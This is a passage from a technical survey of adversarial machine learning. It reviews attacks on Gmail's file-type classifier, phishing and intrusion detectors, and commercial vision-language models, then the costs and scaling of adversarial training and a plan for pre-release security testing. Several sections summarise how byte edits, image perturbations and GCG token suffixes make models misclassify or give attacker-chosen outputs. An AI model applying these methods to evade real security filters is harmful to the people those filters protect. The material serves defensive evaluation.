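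The low speed may also have made the cars look safer. Suppose a system can see a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it. It has about 13 chances to store the sign at 5 mph and about two at 30 mph. An attack that works in 80% of these one-second stretches would then hide the sign on about 5% of approaches at 5 mph but more than 60% at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues also did not try to make false signs appear to the cars, although their formula gives SIB's version of that attack a 64.2% success rate in transfer tests.

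### Malware that must still run

In malware detection, an altered file is a valid adversarial example only if it still opens and does its damage. Nobody checks whether its bytes look natural, so a small perturbation budget means little. The attacker may change thousands of bytes, but only those the file doesn't need to work.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) tested Gmail's attachment scanning with Google's permission. Gmail first checks a file against known malware. It then identifies the file's type, partly with a neural network called Magika, and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika misclassifies a PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner, so an attacker can avoid the best detector without having to fool it.

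Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters, so anyone could attack an exact copy. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues used gradients to choose which bytes to change. They first ignored whether the file still worked, and on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, changing only bytes that can be altered without breaking the file, such as those in comments. Reaching 90% then took 13 bytes.

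They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. They used a single file, chosen because popular antivirus programs did not detect it, and had to remove its extension because a separate rule appeared to send anything labelled as a PDF to the right scanner. The test shows that the attack was possible but does not measure its success rate against the system as a whole.

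Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence that Google could use. Retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters secret reduced the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes to 35%, but an attacker who trained several surrogate models could recover most of the lost success. Adversarial training against 15-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%. They chose a defence that scrambles the bytes before the model processes them, using a secret key and one round of a standard encryption method. An attacker with 512 surrogates then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Gmail now uses this defence, which adds less than a microsecond per file.

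The 50-byte figure is useful for comparing defences, but it does not limit a real attacker. Nasr and colleagues found that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file, and that even random changes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them. They aimed to make Magika strong enough that it is no longer the easiest part of Gmail to attack, and do not claim to have solved the problem.

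### Phishing pages and drift

A phishing page imitates a real website to steal passwords. It has to load in a browser and convince a person, but it does not have to be an exact copy. Some detectors compare a page's logo or screenshot with a reference list of well-known brands. If the page looks like PayPal's but has a different web address, the detector flags it.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven research models, rather than products, on phishing pages that criminals had used. The pages came from an industry database, dated from July 2021 to July 2023, and after cleaning numbered 451,514, imitating 270 brands. Ji and colleagues retrained the detectors with the same brand information, then updated the reference lists with newer logos and screenshots. The table shows the share of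 phishing pages that five of the detectors caught, and how often they flagged legitimate pages.

| Detector | Known brands, old list | Known brands, updated list | All brands, updated list | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 74.46% | 87.97% | 70.47% | 16.24% |
| Involution | 81.31% | 84.77% | 66.67% | 3.96% |
| PhishIntention | 65.59% | 66.22% | 52.68% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 39.09% | 40.58% | 41.33% | 13.52% |
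| PhishZoo | 77.22% | 86.36% | 86.28% | 93.92% |

PhishZoo has the highest detection rate on all brands only because it flags nearly everything. Even Involution's false positive rate of 3.96% would be too high for a browser. If one page in a thousand were a phishing page, Involution would raise about 60 false alarms for every phishing page it caught. PhishIntention's false positive rate of 0% is less certain than it looks because the 2,500 legitimate pages were monthly snapshots of only 100 websites, which provide much less evidence than 2,500 unrelated pages would.

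Phishpedia's results show how drift, a gradual change in the inputs a system receives, makes a fixed test set unreliable. Adding newer logos to its list raised its detection rate by 13.5 percentage points without any change in the attacks. A detector with an outdated list would have the lower rate in use, but a test set of equally old pages would not reveal the drop. Brands missing from the list lowered the rate by another 17.5 points.

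Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Attackers had removed logos, changed their colours, or written a brand's name in capital letters. Some had removed the login form, which certain detectors look for. Such edits and small pixel changes each weakened the logo-based detectors when the researchers applied them to the logos of 110 brands.

### Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detector checks network traffic for signs of an attack. Its input is usually a summary of each connection, with features such as duration and the number of packets and bytes. These features depend on one another, so if an attacker's program changes the average packet size but not the number of packets or bytes, the summary describes a connection that cannot exist. Even a possible summary helps the attacker only if they can produce traffic that matches it and still carries out the attack.

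*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compared 15 detection models in a laboratory test. It used 6.3 million connection summaries from public datasets, about 18% of them from attacks. Alatawi altered attack records with eight methods, including PGD and HopSkipJump, using one neural network as the surrogate, and then tested the other models on the altered records. Because the methods changed feature values rather than real packets, the test shows how sensitive the models are to such changes but not whether anyone could carry out the attacks.

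On average, the models caught 87% of attack records in unaltered data and 67% in a test set that mixed altered and unaltered attack records, so the rate for altered records alone must have been lower than 67%. The most accurate models were not always the most robust. The detection rate of random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 97% to 65%, while that of LightGBM, a similar method, fell only from 98% to 87%.

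Alatawi also trained a group of models to recognise altered records as a separate category, which reduced the average attack success rate from 41% to 3%. However, the training and test records came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate, so this result is weak evidence of how the defence would handle a new attack.

Two other papers question whether gradient attacks matter much in network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real attackers cannot see a detector's gradients and that outsiders are not meant to query it. It considers simple changes that need no knowledge of the model a more practical threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews overlooked models that change over time, which may cause an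 attack crafted against an older version to fail. But Gmail's scanner was vulnerable because its exact parameters were public, so evaluators need to check what attackers can access in each product.

### What attackers have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, for evidence of gradient attacks outside research. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

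For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers released screenshots of 100 evasive pages from this case study with the paper. The tricks they found in a small subset of the pages had been known for decades.

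This sample would probably miss the most successful attacks because it contains pages that made the detector uncertain. An attacker who used gradients well could make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, and nobody would then send the page to an expert. The incident database has a similar gap, because a victim may never learn why a filter failed. The authors answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

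They attribute the lack of such attacks to cost. An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, and gradients are rarely needed. Researchers usually measure cost in queries, which leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

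More recent data also show attackers using other methods. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 5,181 emails that passed the commercial filters of five companies between January and October 2024. Employees had reported the emails, and experts had confirmed that they were malicious. About half contained no link or other web content and tried to start a conversation, for example about an unpaid bill. Another 30% led to a working page with a fake login form, and nearly three-quarters of those pages copied the login page of one of the five companies.

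The attackers put much of their effort into hiding from automated scanners. Some pages showed harmless content to any visitor that looked like a program. Some emails contained a QR code, so that the victim would open the page on a phone outside the company's defences. The median phishing site's web address was 24 days old when the email arrived. Older research had found that criminals sent emails at about the time the site appeared, and many filters came to distrust new addresses.

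Boulila and colleagues suggest that attackers now wait before using a new address to avoid those filters. This may be true of some, but security companies often treat an address as new for 90 days, and about 80% of the addresses were younger than that. The sample shows which tricks get past filters, but it can't be used to measure how often filters fail because it leaves out every email that fooled both the filter and the employees.

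The Gmail study suggests that attackers might find gradients worthwhile when using them saves work. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner takes a lot of skilled work, while changing 13 bytes to fool the model in front of it can be done with a standard algorithm and a public copy of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence also dates from 2022, before AI agents could do much of this work for an attacker. It makes sense to test simple tricks first because past attackers used them, but that is a weak reason to leave out other attacks.

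### Commercial vision-language services

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and returns a text answer. Commercial versions are black boxes, so researchers test them with transfer attacks crafted on public models.

*SGHA-Attack* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 with pixel changes of up to 8/255. On Claude 3.5, the most resistant of the three, the attack had a fooling rate of 67% and produced the attacker's chosen description 26% of the time. An earlier attack on the same model reached 52% and 7%. The model was unchanged, so the increases came from a better attack, and neither set of figures measures the model's robustness.

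Results on public models do not carry over directly to deployed services. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that simple transfer attacks work less well on commercial models, which differ more from the surrogates. The researchers therefore used several surrogates together and varied the input when they tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the newer GPT-5.4. Their attack outperformed earlier ones on all three.

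Models of the same general type can also differ greatly in robustness, so a figure for one service is little help in judging another. In a test of public models, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports a targeted attack success rate of more than 45% for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget.

Errors are also harder to count than with a classifier. A description can be partly right, so researchers have to decide in each study how different it must be before the attack counts as a success. Success rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. They also date quickly, because companies replace these models within months and may change a service without announcing it. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 were already several generations old by late 2026.

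### What the surrounding system changes

Most research tests a model by itself. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that models in practice are part of larger systems. The same model can be safer in one system than in another, depending on what comes before and after it.

**Preprocessing.** Software often crops, resizes or selects parts of an input before the model receives it. This can destroy an adversarial change, but an attacker who knows the procedure can allow for it. Magika read only a few bytes of each file, so the attacker could concentrate on those. When Nasr and colleagues hid the exact positions of those bytes, an attacker with enough surrogate models still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The secret key worked better because it allows too many transformations for an attacker to imitate them all.

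**Several models in series.** Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. An attacker has to get past every layer. Miao et al. (2023) report that Google's phishing page detector also uses two classifiers in series, and that an older evasion method still worked against one of them. If an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each of three independent layers, the chance of passing all three is 12.5%, but if the same trick works on every layer, the chance remains 50%. Layers therefore help most when they examine different things, such as a page's appearance and the age of its address. But a layer that decides which checks an input receives, like Magika, can weaken the whole system.

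**Rate limits and delayed answers.** The first layers of Facebook's system are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The system also delays its responses, so an attacker cannot easily tell which change worked. Limiting queries can be a strong defence against some attacks. At 100 queries a day, the 3,591 queries that HopSkipJump used per image in one test would take 36 days. However, the 320 queries that were enough to win the phishing contest would take just over three days, and a transfer attack needs no queries.

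**Human review.** People can catch attacks that no model recognises, as the employees in the study by Boulila and colleagues did, but checking their reports takes considerable work. Staff at the five companies reported about 14,000 emails a month, of which 3.7% were malicious, so experts had to read about 27 reports to confirm one malicious email. Reviewers also see only what a model or a user passes on to them, so a company that relies on review to make up for a weak classifier needs to know how many of the classifier's errors reach a reviewer.

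## Measurements of the cost of adversarial training

When Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on Gmail's file-type model, the model became less accurate on ordinary files, and they chose a different defence. Adversarial training also takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and it works best with far more data.

### Computation per update

Each update in ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass over a batch of images. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. An ordinary update therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

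In adversarial training, an attack on the batch comes before each update. Every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, but it changes only the images, so the backward pass can skip the slopes for the parameters. Each step then costs about two forward passes. With K attack steps, the cost relative to ordinary training is

$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

which is 7.7 for ten steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* gives a higher figure for ten steps, 9 times an ordinary update. The difference comes from the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs for the original and attacked images. The update takes one forward pass on the originals before the attack, the equivalent of 20 for the attack itself, two to compute the loss, and four for a backward pass over both sets of images. That makes 27, compared with three for an ordinary update.

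Other published ratios differ because researchers use different numbers of steps and count the work differently. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, put the cost at roughly K times that of ordinary training, which amounts to counting each attack step as a full update. Wang cites a range of 3 to 30 times. The formula above gives 3 times for 3 steps and 30 times for about 43 steps.

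Measured running times add another source of variation, because both kinds of training spend time on shared work such as loading images. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced 20 of 100 adversarial epochs (passes through the training set) with ordinary ones and reduced total training time by about 17%. If an adversarial epoch takes r times as long as an ordinary one, the saving is 20% × (1 − 1/r), so r must be between about 6 and 8.

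### Free and single-step training

A backward pass that computes gradients for the parameters can also compute them for the pixels with little extra computation. "Free" adversarial training therefore updates both the parameters and the altered images after each forward and backward pass, then uses the same batch again. If each batch is used eight times and the number of epochs is cut to one-eighth, the total number of passes is about the same as in ordinary training. The drawback is that the network sees the same images several times in a row, and each attack uses gradients from before the latest parameter update.

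Single-step training keeps a separate attack but sets K to 1, which reduces the ratio to 1.7. The attacker moves every pixel value once, in the direction that raises the loss. Johnson and Rim cite earlier research showing that this can work if the attack starts from a random point within the budget and the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, rises and falls on a schedule.

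However, single-step training can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to almost zero, often within an epoch, while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. The network has become robust at the point that the single-step attack reaches, but not at the points between it and the original input.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Let t be the share of the budget that the attacker uses, and suppose the correct category's lead along the attack direction is

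$$\text{lead}(t) = 1 - 6t + 6t^2$$

At the original image, t is 0 and the lead is 1. The slope is −6, so the attack increases t and jumps to the edge of the budget, where t is 1 and the lead is again 1, so the training loss shows no problem. A PGD attack that moves a quarter of the budget at a time finds a lead of −0.125 after its first step and −0.5 after its second.

Trainers can prevent the collapse by penalising networks whose gradients differ greatly in direction between nearby inputs, although computing this penalty adds back some of the computation saved. They can also detect the collapse with little extra computation by running PGD on a small set of images after each epoch, whereas checking only against the training attack would miss it.

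### Other ways to save computation

*Ignition Phase* uses ordinary training for the first 20 epochs, based on the idea that a network can learn basic features such as edges before it learns to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 70.16% to 72.97% and left robust accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged (36.21%, compared with 36.23%). In a separate test, replacing up to 30% of the adversarial epochs with ordinary ones did no harm, but replacing half lowered robust accuracy from 40.13% to 36.8%.

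These baselines are weak. An adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04% on the same test, so Wang and colleagues have not shown that their method would help a leading model. Robust accuracy also fell slightly on CIFAR-100 and by about two points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Johnson and Rim try to train without an attack. Many networks use units that output either zero or their input unchanged. Such a network behaves as a linear function for small changes to the input that switch no unit on or off. Johnson and Rim use the pattern of active units to calculate a few directions in which the output should be especially sensitive, then train the network to respond less along them. This requires extra forward passes but no gradients with respect to the pixels.

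The directions seem to matter. Removing them from adversarial changes reduced the attack success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. Training took about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, and 8.7 times less than training with 40 steps. It matched three-step training for L2 changes of up to 2% of the image's norm, and matched 40-step training for changes of up to 1.2%.

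Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST, where even simple networks do well. For a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, a 2% change would have an L2 norm of about 0.55, close to the leaderboard's budget of 0.5, so a test on colour photographs would be useful. The method may work less well on them, because the larger networks used for them have many more units that a small change could switch on or off.

### Why robust learning needs more data

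*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the need for data with a simple statistical model. There are two categories, and each image is a list of d numbers. The average image is θ in the first category and −θ in the second, where each value of θ is either +1 or −1. Each image is its category's average with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value.

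A learner can flip the signs of all the values in the second category's training images and average all the images to get an estimate w of θ. It then assigns a new image x to the first category if the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ is positive. An attacker who may change each value by ε can move every value against the sign of wᵢ. For an image in the first category, this lowers the score to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

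Errors in w matter much more under attack. On an ordinary image, some raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel, but an attacker can make them all lower it.

The table applies this to images with 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The figures are approximate.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 93% |
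| 20 | Nearly 100% | 99.8% |

One training image is enough for high clean accuracy, but it takes about 14 to reach the same accuracy under attack. If σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one image is still enough for clean accuracy as images get larger, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can improve on this growth by more than a logarithmic factor. Real photographs are far more complicated, so the model shows why more data can help but can't be used to predict how much a real classifier needs.

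The additional images don't need human labels. In this example, a classifier trained on one labelled image can label 20 others with about 98% accuracy, and their average is almost as good as one based on correct labels. Researchers have done the same with photographs, labelling new images with an ordinary classifier and then training adversarially on them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier studies in which more unlabelled images improved robustness.

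Since then, generated images have made training sets much larger. Earlier CIFAR-10 records used up to 50 million of them, and the current leader used 300 million, or 6,000 times the size of the original training set. The generators are trained on CIFAR-10, so they add variety but no new photographs. One model trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy, higher than the previous record, which used both generated images and photographs.

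### Scaling laws for robustness

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. To find one for adversarial training, *Adversarial Robustness Limits* trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. It also varied image quality by using different generators and numbers of generation steps. It did more than 230 training runs in all.

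They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance, written F below, where zero means that the generated images match real ones perfectly by this measure. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, one of their fitted formulas for the loss is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and only better images can reduce it. A separate fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

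$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The record model has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With the best generator's F of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to a loss of 0.695, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.6%. The model's measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The match is partly luck, because the accuracy formula comes from a slightly weaker attack and the training images came from three generators and CIFAR-10.

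Because the exponents are small, halving the first two terms would take about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, or about 365 times as much computation. At the same image quality, this would raise robust accuracy by only 5 points. With unlimited computation, robust accuracy would level off under the formula at about 84% for images of this quality and 90% for perfect ones.

Choosing the right network size can improve robustness without more training compute. The previous record model had 267 million parameters, which was too large for the compute available. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images scored about one percentage point higher, at 71.59%. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the compute to run. The formula predicts that a developer can halve the size of an optimally sized network without losing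 robustness by using about 10% more training compute.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that reaching human performance of about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the record model, and it would take 25,000 of the graphics processors used for AI in 2024 about 3,000 years.

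The exact figure is very uncertain because the curve is almost flat near its limit, where a tiny change in the predicted accuracy enormously changes the computation required. The same formula predicts about 86% at 10²⁵ operations, so nearly all the computation goes to the last few percentage points. Another formula fitted to the same experiments levels off at about 87%, in which case no amount of computation would reach 90%. Both formulas support the conclusion that scaling up current methods is a very inefficient way to approach human performance. A better training method could follow a different curve.

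### What people see in the attacked images

The researchers also had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record model. The three people were right on about 64% of these on average. If the people and GPT-4 had also been right on the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, accuracy on the full test would have been 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

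This is the source of the estimate that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label. The researchers counted fewer invalid images, 727, or about 7% of the test set. They considered an image valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, often because the attack had added features of another animal. The other invalid images did not clearly show anything.

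Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The invalid images account for about 28% of the model's errors, but removing them leaves the gap between people and the model almost unchanged, at about 17 points. The participants also misclassified some of the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The study had three participants, all from the research team, so it is good evidence that invalid images exist but gives only a rough estimate of their number.

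### Training on a billion web images

Scaling looks more promising on ImageNet. Wang introduced AdvXL, a method for adversarial training on very large collections of web images. It saves computation by training mostly on small images with one or two attack steps, then much more briefly on full-size images with three steps.

In a test on a standard-sized network, using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Reducing the images from 224 to 112 pixels per side cut the computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by two percentage points. Without the second stage, the network trained on small images reached only 39.3%.

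Because web images lack category labels, AdvXL uses CLIP's text encoder to turn each caption into an embedding, and trains the image network to map each attacked image close to its caption's embedding. The table shows how results changed with network size and data. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and computation is relative to the first row.

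| Network | Largest training set | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| Huge | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 3.4 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| Large | Larger ImageNet, 13 million | 1.0 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | Larger ImageNet, longer training | 2.0 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | Larger ImageNet, longer training | 3.7 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
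| Large | 400 million web images | 5.2 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion web images | 15.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

A bigger network was no more robust than a smaller one when both trained on ordinary ImageNet, but it scored about two points higher when both had more data. More varied images also improved robustness with no increase in training time, as the first and third rows show.

The largest network has a billion parameters and was trained on more than five billion images, counting repeats. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the previous best model. AdvXL used about 15 times as much computation as that model, and Wang estimates that the same training would have taken more than 300 times as much without the shortcuts.

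AdvXL was trained only against L-infinity changes, but it also improved accuracy under other norms. Under L2 changes of up to 2, the best accuracy rose from 56.2% to 70.4%. A smaller version of AdvXL, with less than a third as many parameters by Wang's count, reached 69.8% under L-infinity with about 60% of the computation, so returns may already be diminishing at this size. These scores are for ordinary ImageNet pictures, and robust accuracy on shifted images can be far lower.

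### Accuracy lost on ordinary images

The loss of accuracy lasts for as long as a model is in use. Bunzel measured it by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. For 184 of them, he found an ordinary network with the same or a related architecture. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The last column compares every robust model with the most accurate ordinary model of any kind.

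| Test set and budget | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The first two columns are a better measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the third also reflects differences in architecture. A loss of 7.6 points can nearly triple the number of errors. If an ordinary network has 96% accuracy, it makes 40 errors per thousand images, while a robust one with 88.4% accuracy makes 116.

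The averages include many old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 60.25% in 2020 to 77.35% in 2024. The CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% robust accuracy has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, about two points below the 95% to 96% that Bunzel uses for similar ordinary networks. AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is higher than that of every ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison.

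However, newer robust models are often trained on more data or for longer than the ordinary networks they are compared with. The same additional training might make an ordinary network more accurate too, so these comparisons can understate how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training. The cleanest test would be to train ordinary and robust versions of the same network on the same data, but Bunzel relied on published accuracies.

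One explanation for the loss of accuracy is that some patterns in the training images help to identify a category but are easy for an attacker to alter. A faint texture might distinguish cats from dogs in most photographs. A robust network has to rely less on that texture than an ordinary network does, so it loses some accuracy on unaltered images. If this explanation is right, better training can reduce the loss but may not eliminate it.

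### Language models

The costs differ for language models because adversarial training usually comes after pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a large body of text. Howe and colleagues trained models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, for tasks such as recognising spam, and then studied them. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and uses gradients to choose tokens that make the model misclassify it.

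Each round of adversarial training consisted of attacking 200 new examples, adding them to a pool, and training the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more.

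Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same data to compare the computation needed for adversarial training with that needed for pretraining. He registered the method and decision rule before examining the results, which leaves less room to pick the most favorable analysis. For eight Pythia spam classifiers, he measured the computation needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% or less while keeping clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. This includes the computation used to generate the attacks.

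The computation needed for defence grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. Every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining computation grew in proportion to N. As a share of pretraining computation, defence therefore fell from about 0.3% for a model with 7.6 million parameters to 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion. This is consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models take more computation to defend, because the absolute amount still rises.

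The interval understates the uncertainty in the trend, because the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, with attacks that strengthened faster. Canale notes that this difference probably inflated the cost for small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a training method, but their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The attack used in training also matters, since no model reached the target when training used random tokens instead of GCG.

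These low figures apply to classifiers with a single task and one kind of attack. Models trained to resist adversarial text at the end of a message did not reliably resist the same attack at the beginning. A chatbot that has to resist many kinds of attack across all its uses would need much broader training.

Attackers also benefit from more computation. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of examples. For every model size they studied, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and they suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if this trend continues. For now, a defender who keeps the same model has to increase computation faster than the attacker to maintain the same level of protection.

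### When the expense is worth paying

A developer can avoid most of the computation by starting from a published robust model, but the loss of accuracy affects every input. Suppose a share q of inputs are attacked versions of ordinary images, and an error on one of them costs c times as much as an ordinary error. An undefended model gets almost every attacked input wrong. Adversarial training then reduces the total cost of errors if

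$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,c \;>\; \frac{a_{\text{ordinary}}-a_{\text{robust}}}{r}$$

where the two values of a are the models' clean accuracies and r is the robust model's accuracy under attack.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy and a robust one with the leaderboard's average scores (87.49% clean and 53.44% robust), the right-hand side is 0.16. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network is worth using only when more than 14% of inputs are attacks. For the model with 73.71% robust accuracy, the threshold is about 3%. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, that model is worth using when more than about one input in 3,200 is an attack.

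The case for adversarial training is strongest when attackers can submit digital files directly, obtain the model or a close copy, and do serious damage by causing a single error. Adversarial training has also withstood adaptive attacks better than most alternatives, many of which failed completely. The extra computation may cost little compared with the damage from a successful attack, especially if the developer trains a model once and uses it for years.

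The case against adversarial training is that many products rarely face this kind of attack, and the training may even make a content filter easier to evade with an image editor. Robust accuracy may also be lower on the product's own images than on the test set. If it is a third lower, the share of inputs that must be attacks to justify the training rises by half. A defence suited to the particular system, such as Gmail's secret key, may provide enough protection without reducing accuracy.

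The calculation also assumes that each attack matters separately. If the attacker needs only one success and has many images to choose from, even the best model will almost certainly fail on at least one. Adversarial training then makes little sense unless other parts of the system prevent the attacker from finding and using that image.

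## What large-scale security testing before deployment requires

Suppose a carmaker wants to test a new road-sign classifier before release. The classifier takes a camera image cropped to a sign and assigns it to one of 100 categories, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". The carmaker's test cars have collected millions of these images. Any company that tests a classifier faces much the same decisions as this hypothetical carmaker.

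### The threat model

A traffic-sign classifier with 100 categories can mistake one sign for another in 9,900 ways, most of which do little harm. An attacker is more likely to want to hide a stop sign or make cars read a higher speed limit. Testers should list the dangerous mistakes and run targeted attacks that try to cause them, along with an untargeted attack in which any error counts as a success.

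Anyone can buy the car and try to extract the classifier's parameters from its computer, so assuming a white-box attacker is prudent. This attacker can put stickers on a sign but cannot edit the camera's digital image. The main test should therefore allow large changes within a small area, for example 10% of the sign's face. A sticker also has to work from many distances and angles, so each attack step might average the gradient over 20 random views. Pixel changes of up to 8/255 are a less realistic threat here, but testing them takes little compute and is repeatable, which makes it useful for comparing versions of the classifier.

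### Images from the intended use

The test images should come from the roads, seasons and cameras that the product will meet. A large number of images is not enough if they resemble one another. Suppose a car records m images of each sign, and the results on two images of the same sign have a correlation of ρ. Then n images carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

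unrelated ones. With 20 images per sign and a correlation of 0.8, a million images are worth about 62,000. Taking one image per sign from many more drives avoids most of this loss.

Rare conditions need extra images. Measuring robust accuracy to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 2,400 images, but if one image in 1,000 shows a sign in snow at night, a random sample of a million contains only about 1,000 such images. The carmaker can collect more and then weight the condition by its true frequency in the overall score. It should also report the condition separately, because a rare condition barely changes the overall score. If robust accuracy is 40% in snow at night and 72% otherwise, the overall score is 71.97%.

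### How many labels the test needs

Relative robustness needs no labels, and for an accurate classifier it is close to robust accuracy. It exceeds robust accuracy only by the share of wrong answers that the attack failed to change, which cannot be larger than the clean error rate. Therefore

$$\text{relative robustness} - \text{clean error rate} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{relative robustness}$$

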